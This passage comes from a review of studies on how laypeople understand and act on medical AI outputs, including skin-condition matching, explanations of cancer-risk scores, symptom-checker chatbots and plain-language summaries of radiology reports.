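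Skin conditions are also unusually hard to match this way. Rory Sayres, the study's lead author, told HCPLive that a tool might have to consider hundreds of conditions (*Patient Awareness of Dermatologic Conditions Using AI*, 2026). Many are red, itchy patches that differ in details a layperson has never learned to look for.

Clinicians don't make full use of an AI's answers either. Google Research's *Rory Sayres*, a profile page that summarizes Sayres's papers, describes an earlier study in which an AI tool matched dermatologists' main diagnosis in 63% of cases. Primary care doctors matched the dermatologists' diagnosis in 48% of cases without the tool and 58% with it.

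### Naming a condition and choosing what to do

Most people with a rash need to decide whether to treat it at home, make an appointment or seek urgent care, and the tool helped very little with that decision. People in the control group chose the step that dermatologists recommended in about 60% of evaluations. The AI produced no statistically significant improvement. With the dermatologists' answers, the figure was 63.5% according to Sayres and Liu and 62.95% according to Practical Dermatology. Both sources describe this gain of about three points as significant, but it is far smaller than the 28-point gain in naming.

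People who used the AI were also slightly more likely to choose a step that was less urgent than a dermatologist's choice (30%, compared with 27% in the control group). If their overall accuracy stayed near 60%, choices that were too urgent must have fallen from about 13% to 10%. They would then have made fewer unnecessary visits but missed more necessary ones. Whether this did harm depends on the cases, since treating mild eczema at home for another week matters much less than ignoring a skin cancer.

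The cards were partly responsible. Google had chosen not to tell people what to do, and dermatologists had written general treatment information for each condition. A reader could not tell from a psoriasis card whether the psoriasis in their photo was mild or severe, although that would affect how soon they should see a doctor.

Web searches without AI have also improved people's diagnoses but not their judgment of urgency. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, gave each of 5,000 US adults a short written case and asked them to imagine that it was happening to a close family member. Participants named up to three possible diagnoses and chose how urgently the person needed care, then searched the internet and answered again. The share with a correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%, but the share who chose the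 right level of urgency barely changed, from 74.5% to 74.1%. After the search, 6.2% of people switched from a wrong level of urgency to the right one, and 6.6% did the reverse.

Before the search, participants could often judge urgency without knowing what the illness was. They correctly named only 40% of the emergencies but recognised 87% of them as urgent. For cases that needed only self-care, they named 67% and judged the urgency correctly in 69%. Severe symptoms can make it obvious that someone needs help, but knowing the name of a mild illness may not be enough to convince people that they can wait.

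HCPLive reports two ideas for closing the gap in Google's tool. Yun Liu, another Google researcher, suggested more precise and better-ranked predictions, while Sayres suggested clearer recommendations or cues about severity and urgency. The experiment better supports Sayres's idea. Even the dermatologists' answers, the best predictions possible in this study, improved the choice of next step by only about three points. To improve it much further, the tool would probably have to assess how serious the user's own case is. It would then be giving advice, which people might follow even when it was wrong.

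*Can AI Clarify Common Skin Concerns?*, a short commentary in the trade publication AMJ, also treats uncertainty about the next step as the main weakness, warning that people may feel more confident after using the AI without understanding what to do. The tool's maker ran the experiment, and Sayres and Liu both reported owning Google stock, but the published results include the weak ones as well as the strong ones.

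### People with skin problems of their own

Before the online experiment, Google had studied a version of the tool in a setting closer to ordinary use. *Navigating Skin Concerns with AI* (Sayres, Devon-Sand and colleagues, CHI conference, 2025) describes how 110 people in a Californian community used the app on their own skin and saw a clinician immediately afterwards. Google worked with Stanford University and the Santa Clara Family Health Plan, many of whose members rely on public insurance. The team translated the app into the participants' four main languages.

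Significantly more people could correctly name their condition after using the app (p = 0.011). Sayres and Liu report a 260% increase, or 3.6 times as many people, but add that the rate was still low. There was no control group, so some of the increase might have come from people spending a few minutes thinking about their skin or searching the web.

Interviews showed that people relied heavily on finding the textbook picture that looked most like their own skin, and paid less attention to other ways of deciding. So the choice of pictures for each condition matters too. Inflammation that looks red on light skin may look purple or brown on dark skin, and a textbook may show a severe case when the user has a mild one. Either way, the user could reject the right condition because the picture doesn't look like their skin. Sayres and colleagues therefore call for pictures that cover a range of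 skin tones and severities, and Sayres and Liu add different parts of the body.

Lutton (2026), in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, reports that the larger experiment drew on 127 patients' cases and did not account for skin tone. So even if naming improved on average, it could have improved less, or not at all, among people whose skin the pictures represented poorly.

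*Bridging the Gap Between Community, Academia, and Industry*, by Devon-Sand, Siegel and colleagues, reports interim results from the first 75 people to use the app in the community project. The share who felt able to name their condition rose from 31% to 46%, but their level of concern and their planned next steps did not change significantly. These people were deciding about their own bodies, so the use of imaginary patients can't be the only reason the online experiment also found a weak effect on next steps.

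The app was more clearly useful during a consultation, when participants could open it and show the clinician the picture they had chosen. One said it made communication easier "because I can show the doctor why I think it is a specific syndrome". The clinician could then correct a bad match, which the app could not do. Clinicians found the app helpful 92% of the time and judged its predictions generally consistent with their own assessment 86% of the time. The second figure is not an independent measure of accuracy, because clinicians who had seen the app's suggestions may have been more inclined to agree with them.

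### Searching with a photo or with words

In *Assessing the Public's Preferences and Outcomes in Using Online Resources*, a survey about skin conditions, 51.4% of participants chose visual aids as one of the most valuable features of an online resource, while only 35.6% chose accurate information.

In *Searching for Dermatology Information Online using Images vs Text*, Krogue, Sayres and colleagues (2024) asked 372 Americans with a visible skin concern to look it up with both Google Lens, which uses a photo to find pictures of similar-looking conditions, and an ordinary Google text search. Half used Lens first. More than 90% were at least somewhat satisfied with each method, and satisfaction did not differ significantly between them. Overall, 40.9% preferred the image search and 30.9% preferred the text search.

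Most of that preference came from people who had used the image search first, so familiarity with the first tool probably influenced their answers. The researchers, all from Google, did not collect the photos or check the results, so the study can't show which method gave people better information. For future searches, 82.5% wanted to include images, usually along with text. They commented that a photo spared them from finding the right words, while text let them search more precisely.

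*Image Training, Using Random Images of Melanoma* compared novices who learned from random pictures of melanoma with novices who learned from written rules like the ABCDE rule. Both groups were tested on melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them. The two methods improved specificity (recognizing harmless lesions as harmless) by similar amounts, but neither improved sensitivity (recognizing melanomas). The AI in the mole experiment likewise helped laypeople mainly with harmless moles.

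## Written reasons and charts: a cancer-risk calculator and symptom checkers

Tools that work from symptoms and medical history have no image to mark or compare with others. They explain their results in sentences or in charts that show how much each symptom or risk factor counted. Experiments published between 2021 and 2024 measured how clear, satisfying and trustworthy people find these explanations. Later studies have looked more closely at what people do with the advice.

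### How two methods explain one risk

QCancer is a formula that helps British general practitioners (GPs) estimate the probability that a patient has an undiagnosed cancer. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, studied its estimates for cancer of the stomach or gullet, which depend on 15 inputs such as age, smoking and weight loss. One of their invented patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, has indigestion, has trouble swallowing and has lost her appetite. QCancer puts her risk at 31.9%. UK guidelines recommend referral for suspected cancer when the risk reaches 3%.

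The researchers explained these estimates with two methods, Occlusion-1 and SHAP. Both compare the patient with a "baseline" patient, a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex who doesn't smoke and has no symptoms. Occlusion-1 resets one input to its baseline value, keeps the others unchanged and measures how much the predicted risk changes. SHAP repeats this for every combination of kept and reset values among the other inputs, then takes a weighted average.

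Let *f*(*S*) be the predicted risk when the inputs in a set *S* keep the patient's values and all the others take baseline values. With *M* inputs in total, the values for input *i* are

Occlusion-1(*i*) = *f*(all inputs) − *f*(all inputs except *i*)

SHAP(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* plus *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the weight, which is the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* would switch before *i* if the inputs switched from baseline to the patient's values one at a time in random order.

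Suppose a simpler calculator has only two inputs and predicts these risks:

| | Non-smoker | Smoker |
|---|---|---|
| No difficulty swallowing | 1% | 3% |
| Difficulty swallowing | 5% | 15% |

For a smoker who has difficulty swallowing, Occlusion-1 gives the swallowing problem 12 percentage points (15 − 3) and smoking 10 (15 − 5). SHAP averages what each factor adds with and without the other. The swallowing problem adds 4 points for a non-smoker and 12 for a smoker, so its SHAP value is 8. Smoking adds 2 points without the swallowing problem and 10 with it, so its value is 6.

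The SHAP values add up to 14, the difference between this patient's estimated risk of 15% and the 1% baseline. The Occlusion-1 values add up to 22 because the extra risk from having both factors is counted once for each factor. Neither method is wrong. SHAP divides the extra risk among the inputs, while Occlusion-1 shows how the estimate would change if one input were different.

The double counting is much larger for the 65-year-old woman. Occlusion-1 assigns 30.8 points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite, and subtracts 2.2 for her body mass index. These add up to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk of 31.9%, so a patient who read them as parts of that total would be badly confused.

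The wording could also mislead. The formula would put her risk at only 1.1% if she could swallow normally, but the text version states that "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%", which could easily sound like a rise of about a third. Rago and colleagues call such explanations "actionable" because they show which changes to the inputs would alter the result. This is mostly untrue for a patient, since she can't change her age, and a treatment that eased her swallowing would not remove a tumour.

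### Charts against text

Rago and colleagues tested SHAP explanations as bar charts and Occlusion-1 explanations as either bar charts or lists of sentences. They left out a text version of SHAP because they thought simple sentences would misrepresent it. Ninety-four members of the public and 69 UK medical students each judged explanations for four invented patients. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two of the patients. For the other two, half saw Occlusion-1 charts and half saw Occlusion-1 text. A note above every explanation described what the percentages meant.

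Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they thought they understood each explanation and how much they would trust it.

| Explanation | Felt understanding, public | Felt understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 | 4.82 | unclear |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 | 5.06 | 6.03 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 | 5.41 | 5.66 |

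(The paper prints 6.73 for the unclear value, but this must be a mistake, because it also describes that score as the lowest.)

Both groups felt they understood the text significantly better than the SHAP chart (p = 0.001 for the public, p = 0.008 for students). The Occlusion-1 chart had no such advantage over the SHAP chart, so the simpler method alone doesn't explain the preference for text. When the content was the same, the public found text clearer than a chart by about one point (p = 0.030), while the students showed no difference. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, and the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart.

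The researchers also tested understanding with two tasks. In the easier one, participants had to name the input that had counted most, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three of four right. In the harder one, they had to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The odds in the paper convert to success rates of about 32% for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1 among the public, and about 24% and 39% among the students. Only the students' rate for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing.

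On the previous page, participants had read a note with nearly the same wording as the correct answer. Rago and colleagues accept that the question may have been too hard, but the public's ratings of 5.5 to 6.5 still look high for people who couldn't pick out what the numbers meant. Because the researchers pooled the Occlusion-1 charts and text in this test, it can't show whether people understood the text better or only felt that they did.

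The same paper mentions an earlier study by Szymanski and colleagues in which laypeople preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than text. The format people prefer may therefore vary by setting, and it may not be the one they understand best. The QCancer experiment also had no group that saw the risk without an explanation, and it did not label any of the estimates right or wrong, so it couldn't show whether a chart or a sentence would have helped participants spot a bad estimate.

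### Reasons from a symptom checker

Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, looked at ten commercial symptom checkers and found that they usually explained their results in a single sentence. They then showed 750 healthy people in the UK a three-minute video of a chatbot consultation that ended with a diagnosis of either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head that needs urgent care.

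Participants saw one of four versions. For temporal arteritis, they were:

- an "input influence" explanation, which named the symptoms behind the diagnosis (severe pain at the temples, and a painful scalp and jaw)
- a "social proof" explanation, which stated that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis
- a counterfactual explanation, which described what would have changed the result (without the pain in the scalp and jaw, the chatbot would have suggested migraine)
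- no explanation.

Participants then answered 12 questions about their faith in the system, their willingness to follow it, and how satisfying and understandable they found it. The type of explanation made no significant difference for migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09), though the result for temporal arteritis was closer to significance. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations have little effect on trust when people already know the disease. Someone who knows what a migraine is can check the diagnosis against that knowledge and has little need for the chatbot's reason.

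This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanations matter more for an unfamiliar disease. P-values of 0.65 and 0.09 don't show that the two effects differ, which would take a direct test. Ratings differed between the diseases within several explanation types, but they also differed among people who saw no explanation (p = 0.006), so the diseases themselves could account for much of the pattern. With only about 94 people for each combination of disease and explanation, the study could also have missed small effects.

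A more basic problem with the social proof explanation is that it doesn't tell users what share of people with their symptoms have the disease, which they need to know. The sentence about 8,217 people would still be true if another 80,000 with the same symptoms had received a different diagnosis. Woodcock and colleagues deliberately avoided such proportions because they are known to affect how people judge explanations. They chose a large number because people in pilot interviews had taken smaller ones as a sign of a less advanced AI.

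Among participants who saw the migraine diagnosis, 57.5% agreed that the patient should follow the chatbot's advice, compared with 71.2% of those who saw the temporal arteritis diagnosis. A doctor had checked that the videos were medically accurate, so the participants who disagreed were doubting sound advice. Woodcock and colleagues take this scepticism as evidence that symptom checkers don't cause automation bias, but only wrong advice could have revealed over-reliance. In Kopka and colleagues' athlete's foot experiment, about three-quarters of people followed wrong advice.

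Of the 195 participants who left a comment, 59 were afraid that the chatbot had missed something more serious. None of its explanations dealt with that fear. For example, telling people that without the jaw pain the diagnosis would have been migraine doesn't rule out a stroke. Woodcock and colleagues recommend that symptom checkers find out which other diseases a user has in mind and explain why they are less likely.

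### When the diagnosis changes

In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) asked whether an explanation's value depends on when people receive it. Eighty American students each played a patient with stomach trouble who consulted a simulated AI called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. When the patient did not improve, it ordered more tests and correctly changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease.

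One group received no explanation. Another began with a tutorial on how MediBot worked, including an example in which its first diagnosis was wrong. Each week, a third group saw a chart of the probability of each disease, with text explaining the current decision. These weekly explanations raised satisfaction mainly around the time the diagnosis changed. The tutorial did not prevent the fall in satisfaction, but people who had seen it understood better at the end why MediBot's diagnosis had changed.

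In a second experiment, 113 students followed a similar case. Each saw either no explanation, a written rationale, the rationale with charts, or the rationale with examples of earlier patients. In weeks three and four, when the treatment was visibly failing, students who had charts or examples were more satisfied than those with the written rationale alone or no explanation. The written rationale alone was mostly no better than no explanation. By the last two weeks, when MediBot had found the right diagnosis, all four groups were equally satisfied.

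This seems to conflict with the QCancer results, in which the public preferred text to charts, but the comparisons were different. Rago and colleagues replaced a chart with a short list of sentences, while Alam and Mueller added charts or examples to a longer text. A chart alone could be worse than text and still be useful when added to it.

Alam and Mueller treat the higher satisfaction as a benefit, because a patient who loses trust in a reasonable system may stop using it before it reaches the right diagnosis. MediBot had made the best diagnosis it could from the information available, but the explanations improved people's opinion of it most in the weeks when that diagnosis was wrong. In those weeks, people with charts or examples also rated it as more accurate than the other two groups did. MediBot later corrected itself in the story, but a real patient whose treatment is failing may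 be better off dissatisfied if that leads them to see a doctor.

### Newer work on counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations have attracted more attention since then, partly because they resemble how people explain things to each other. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study of clinical scenarios with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-in patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones.

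A counterfactual can also be a picture. An image generator alters a scan until the AI gives a different answer, and the viewer compares the two versions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 118 people in which these pictures scored higher for trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heatmap.

These results make counterfactuals attractive to designers, but a flawed system can produce them just as easily. If a symptom checker gives jaw pain too little weight, it will accurately report that removing the jaw pain would not have changed its answer. The user learns how the system behaves, but still has to know how much jaw pain should count to notice the error.

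### The public and chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how people use chatbots to assess symptoms, which is closer to what many people now do. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used chatbots, one based on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

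When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than these people at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high, and about as well at choosing an action.

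Google's skin tool, by contrast, helped people name conditions much more often than their own searches did. It worked from a photograph and showed possible conditions on cards. Chatbot users had to decide which symptoms to mention and then find the useful parts of the reply. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations. In 16, the user began with incomplete information, and the user later added the missing information in only 7 of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

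Poor descriptions explain only part of the failure. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, roughly twice as often as users included one in their final answer. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' own judgment added less than five percentage points.

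This comparison is one of the few direct measures of how well laypeople separate an AI's good suggestions from its bad ones, although some users may have listed ideas of their own. The researchers didn't vary the chatbots' reasons, so the comparison doesn't show what effect those reasons had. The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask for the missing symptoms and give fewer wrong suggestions. That would help users even if they became no better at choosing among the suggestions.

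### Does a satisfying reason help people catch a mistake?

People's satisfaction with an AI's reasons is very weak evidence that they could detect a wrong one. Members of the public felt fairly confident about the QCancer percentages but could not say what they meant. In Alam and Mueller's second experiment, the explanations people liked best made a wrong diagnosis seem more accurate. Physicians responded similarly in Wagner and Schlippe's survey of chest X-ray explanations, where 88% of participants agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, but half trusted its wrong diagnoses.

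Khanna, Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *AI Transparency Paradox*. They paid 257 Chinese medical students according to the accuracy of their diagnoses. The students estimated the probability of different diagnoses before and after seeing advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The paper reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but this seems to leave out the losses. Including them gives 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6, or about 1.9 points.

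The students treated correct explained advice as if it came from an AI with 88% accuracy, and wrong explained advice as if it came from one with 79% accuracy. They were somewhat more sceptical of the wrong advice but still trusted it more than the AI's real record justified. They also underestimated how much the explanations would persuade them. If medical students can't predict this, designers can learn little about an explanation's influence from a layperson saying it was helpful. Laypeople who read a language model's explanations of moles showed the same pattern of larger gains and larger losses. According to Columbia DBMI's account, fluent text can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct".

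Laypeople can, however, check very well the facts about themselves that a reason cites, such as whether they smoke, how old they are and whether their jaw hurts. If an explanation lists "no difficulty swallowing" and the user can hardly eat, the user has found an error that no doctor could see from the result alone. Many of the conversations in Bean and colleagues' study might have gone better if the chatbot had first listed the symptoms it was using and asked what was missing. None of these experiments included such errors to test whether people would notice them, although that would be easy to do.

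Checking the inputs doesn't help when they are correct but the system draws the wrong conclusion from them. In that case, an explanation might have to include evidence against the result as well as for it. The review of medical imaging describes a test in which this approach improved diagnostic accuracy and brought trust closer in line with the AI's reliability, but only ten people took part. Laypeople may also still need a doctor to judge which evidence is stronger.

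## Plain-language summaries of lung-screening scans

Language models can also summarize a radiologist's report in everyday words. The finding then comes from a doctor, but the model can introduce mistakes when summarizing it.

### Reports written for doctors

Patients often receive scan reports before a doctor has discussed the results with them. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients saw 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan did. Morris Panner, president of the imaging company Intelerad, told the magazine that a report is meant to help a medical expert take the next step, while a patient mainly wants to know "Am I OK?" When Panner put his own scan results into a chatbot, it replied that he looked fine in general but might want to ask a doctor a question or two.

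*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI-simplified reports. By a standard readability formula, the original CT reports required a university reading level and the simplified ones suited readers aged 11 to 13. In the UK, where patients can read their reports in the NHS App, the average reading age is about nine, so even the simplified versions may be too hard for many people.

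Lung screening uses CT scans to look for early cancer in people at high risk, mostly because they have smoked. It often finds nodules, small spots that are usually harmless, so many reports need explaining. The review *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* describes a survey of 2,049 trial participants with lung nodules. Six to eight weeks into the trial, 9.4% reported moderate distress about the nodule and 7.2% reported severe distress. People were more distressed if no clinician had told them about the nodule promptly. Only about 6% of those enrolled in the trial answered the survey, so the percentages may not be typical.

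### What a summary changes

The left column below shows a hypothetical report from a first screening scan. It uses Lung-RADS, a standard scale for these scans. A score of 1 or 2 is negative, and the next scan is due in a year. A score of 3 or 4 calls for closer follow-up, most often another scan within three or six months. An added "S" marks an important finding other than lung cancer.

| Invented report | Faithful summary | Flawed summary |
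|---|---|---|
| 7 mm solid nodule, right upper lobe | There is a small spot in the upper part of your right lung. | There is a small spot in the upper part of your right lung. |
| Probably benign | It is probably harmless, but the scan can't rule out cancer. | It is harmless. |
| Moderate coronary artery calcification | There is calcium in the arteries of your heart, which can be a sign of heart disease. Ask your doctor about it. | (nothing) |
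| Lung-RADS 3S. Low-dose CT in 6 months | You need another scan in six months. | You need another scan in six months. |

Both summaries replace the technical terms. A summary can also start with the next scan, which the report leaves until the end. The flawed version changes "probably benign" to "harmless" and omits the heart finding. It is shorter and easier to read than the faithful one, and nothing in it looks wrong. Someone who read only this version could correctly answer every question about it, including when to have the next scan, and still not know that their heart needs attention. They might also skip the scan because they think the spot is harmless.

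*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* also warns that simplified reports may lose important nuance, convey uncertainty poorly or change the meaning.

### The lung-screening survey

Juan Serna, Jae Ho Sohn and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, conducted the largest study of such summaries for lung screening. They published it in *Radiology Advances* in early 2026 as "Self-reported comprehension of large language model-generated summaries of lung cancer screening reports", according to Sohn Lab's *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs*.

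The Radiological Society of North America's article *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a study that used three real reports with the patients' details removed. One was negative, one was negative for cancer but contained complex incidental findings (findings unrelated to the purpose of the scan), and one was highly suspicious for cancer. A secure version of ChatGPT simplified each report, and a radiologist checked the result for accuracy. In July 2025, 1,815 US adults from an online panel imagined being the patient. For each case, they read the original report and answered questions, then read the AI version and answered again.

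The survey also tested what people had understood by asking about the main finding and the next step, even though its title includes "self-reported".

| Report | Main finding | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Most people understood the original, and the summary still helped a little | Improved |
| Negative for cancer, with incidental findings | Larger improvement than for the negative report | Many struggled with the original, and the summary helped markedly |
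| Suspicious for cancer | Larger improvement than for the negative report | Many struggled with the original, and the summary helped markedly, but some still chose the wrong step |

The gain on next steps matters most, because Google's skin tool barely improved people's choice of what to do. The summaries probably helped more because a radiologist's report usually recommends a follow-up, which a summary can repeat, whereas users of the skin tool had to decide for themselves. Even so, when participants commented on what was missing, they most often asked for clearer guidance on next steps and urgency.

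Anxiety fell for all three reports, including the suspicious one. More people also said they would wait for their scheduled appointment instead of contacting their provider the same day. This shift was smallest for the suspicious report, which is reassuring because waiting is riskiest in that case.

People who rated their English literacy as low improved the most on tests of understanding, and their anxiety fell more. This may be only because they had more room to improve. But technical reports are also least useful to them, so a benefit concentrated among them would be valuable.

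### How much comes from reading twice

Everyone in the lung-screening survey read the original report before the summary, so they had already thought about the case and knew which questions to expect. Some of the improvement could therefore come from repetition. So could some of the fall in anxiety, because a frightening report may be less frightening the second time. To measure this, the researchers would have needed a group that read the original twice.

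Another way to avoid the problem is to show each person only one version. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 803 online participants either a radiologist's report on a brain scan or ChatGPT's simplification of it. Participants who read the original averaged 5.61 out of 7 on a quiz about the report, and those who read the simplified version averaged 5.78. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but tiny, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Anxiety was practically the same in both groups.

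These results don't prove that repetition caused most of the gains in the lung-screening survey. More than 80% of Alarifi and colleagues' participants had a university degree, and they scored so well on the original report that a summary could add little. The trial also used only one report, about a different organ. But it shows that simplification can have very little effect on tested understanding, and that clearer wording doesn't necessarily calm people. People who understood the report better were slightly more anxious (r = 0.18), although this correlation explains only about 3% of the variation in anxiety.

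People's own ratings are much more favourable. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues pooled, lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 on average and of the simplified ones at 4.04. Reading the same findings twice can't explain all of this difference. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients read an original report and an AI summary in random order, without knowing which was which, and found the summaries much easier to understand even after the researchers adjusted for the order. However, Alabed and colleagues caution that how well people think they understand a report doesn't always match how well they actually do, as the QCancer experiment also found.

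### Errors and omissions

Alabed and colleagues pooled 13 of the studies in their review to estimate how often AI-simplified reports contain an error, meaning inaccurate, missing or invented information. The pooled rate was 7.2%. The raw rate was lower, at 4.5% (353 of 7,774 reports), because the pooling method gives small studies more weight than their number of reports would. Errors that could matter clinically, for instance by changing the diagnosis or its severity, occurred in 0.9% of reports, but this figure comes from only two studies (38 of 4,037 reports).

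Current models probably do better than those in the review, which covers studies published from 2022 to 2025. Clinicians rated the accuracy of GPT-4's reports at 4.77 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for the older GPT-3.5. Across all models, they gave the summaries 4.45 for accuracy, but only 3.93 for suitability for release to patients and 3.79 for agreement that there was no potential for harm.

A count of errors can also miss problems of emphasis. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, medical reviewers found no invented findings. But in 18% of their 120 ratings, they reported that a summary played down something significant, and in 12% that it played up something insignificant. In 10%, they thought the summary might lead a patient to a wrong conclusion about the report. Patients felt confident that they understood in 26% of their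 ratings of the original reports and 98% of their ratings of the summaries. Only four patients took part, but their confidence, despite the reviewers' concerns, is what one would expect if summaries that play down a finding are as easy to read as those that don't.

Errors also turned up in a trial with real patients. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) describes how 200 people with cancer received either standard or AI-simplified reports of their follow-up scans. The simplified reports were easier to understand, but the model had introduced clinically relevant errors, so radiologists had to review every report. AuntMinnie's *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports* quotes Philipp Prucker and colleagues, who ran the trial, as concluding that language models can be useful "provided that expert review mechanisms are maintained".

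### Whether readers notice

These studies give good reason to believe that summaries help people understand a report, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. They provide almost no evidence on whether summaries help people judge if it is right. A radiologist had checked all the summaries in the lung-screening survey, so participants had no mistakes to find. The patient outcomes in Alabed and colleagues' review were ratings of qualities such as understanding, satisfaction, trust and empathy.

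Patients' preferences don't show whether a summary is accurate. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* collected 2,965 comparisons from 314 patients, who preferred the AI's version to the radiologist's in 63.3% of them. The strongest predictor of their choice was how easy each version was to understand, and an inaccurate summary can be as easy to understand as an accurate one.

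The closest test of whether laypeople notice poor content used answers to medical questions instead of summaries. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing their source.

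| Average rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understanding of the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Shekar and colleagues emphasise that people rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Comparing low-accuracy with high-accuracy AI answers is more useful for assessing whether people detect errors. People rated the low-accuracy answers only 8 percentage points lower for validity and 0.2 points lower for trust, and still judged 87% of them valid.

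One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help, but that "this is not guaranteed". Its answer sounds careful, and a layperson would have no obvious reason to reject it.

Some answers in the "low accuracy" group may have been incomplete rather than wrong, because an answer fell into this group if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a separate test, physicians rated AI answers lower than doctors' answers when they knew the source, but not when they didn't. The researchers may therefore have classed some acceptable answers as inaccurate, in which case laypeople were right to accept them.

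The comparison with doctors is also weakened because some of the HealthTap answers were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length or readability score, but readability formulas don't account for garbled sentences. People may have preferred the AI's answers partly because they were better written. But clear writing doesn't always raise trust. The fistula patients found AI summaries of simple cases clearer than the original reports but equally trustworthy. In a study of 32 patients that Alabed and colleagues include, trust was slightly lower for the simplified report (4.09 out of 5) than for the radiologist's (4.48).

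GPT-3 is far behind current models, and participants saw one question and one answer about someone else's problem. A newer model would give fewer poor answers, but those would probably be at least as well written as GPT-3's.

### Checking a summary against the report

Unlike Shekar and colleagues' participants, a patient with a summary can usually see the original report too. Alabed and colleagues report that patients in several studies wanted to see both versions side by side. In the invented example, a reader who compared them could notice that the summary dropped "probably", or ask what "coronary artery calcification" meant and why the summary left it out. Linking each sentence of a summary to the matching line of the report would make the comparison easier.

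The people who most need a summary are the least able to check it against the original report. Someone with limited English who can't follow the original won't see what the summary left out. Comparing the two also won't reveal a radiologist's mistake, because an accurate summary repeats it in plainer words. The patient may then find the false result easier to understand and, since summaries made people more willing to wait, feel less urgency to ask about it.

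For now, the main protection is a clinician who reads the summary before the patient does. The American College of Radiology tells patients in a handout, *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, that radiologists remain responsible for interpreting the images. Alabed and colleagues support review by clinicians but doubt that most radiology departments have time for it. Patients who paste a report into a chatbot at home, as Panner did, get no such review. None of the 38 studies examined what happens when patients do this.

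## Confidence scores shown with each result

Developers use confidence scores to point out doubtful findings automatically, as a clinician can when checking a summary before the patient reads it. Of the six formats, this is the only one whose main purpose is to tell people when to doubt a result. It can work only if the score is lower when the system is more likely to be wrong, and if people know what the score measures.

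### Three meanings of one number

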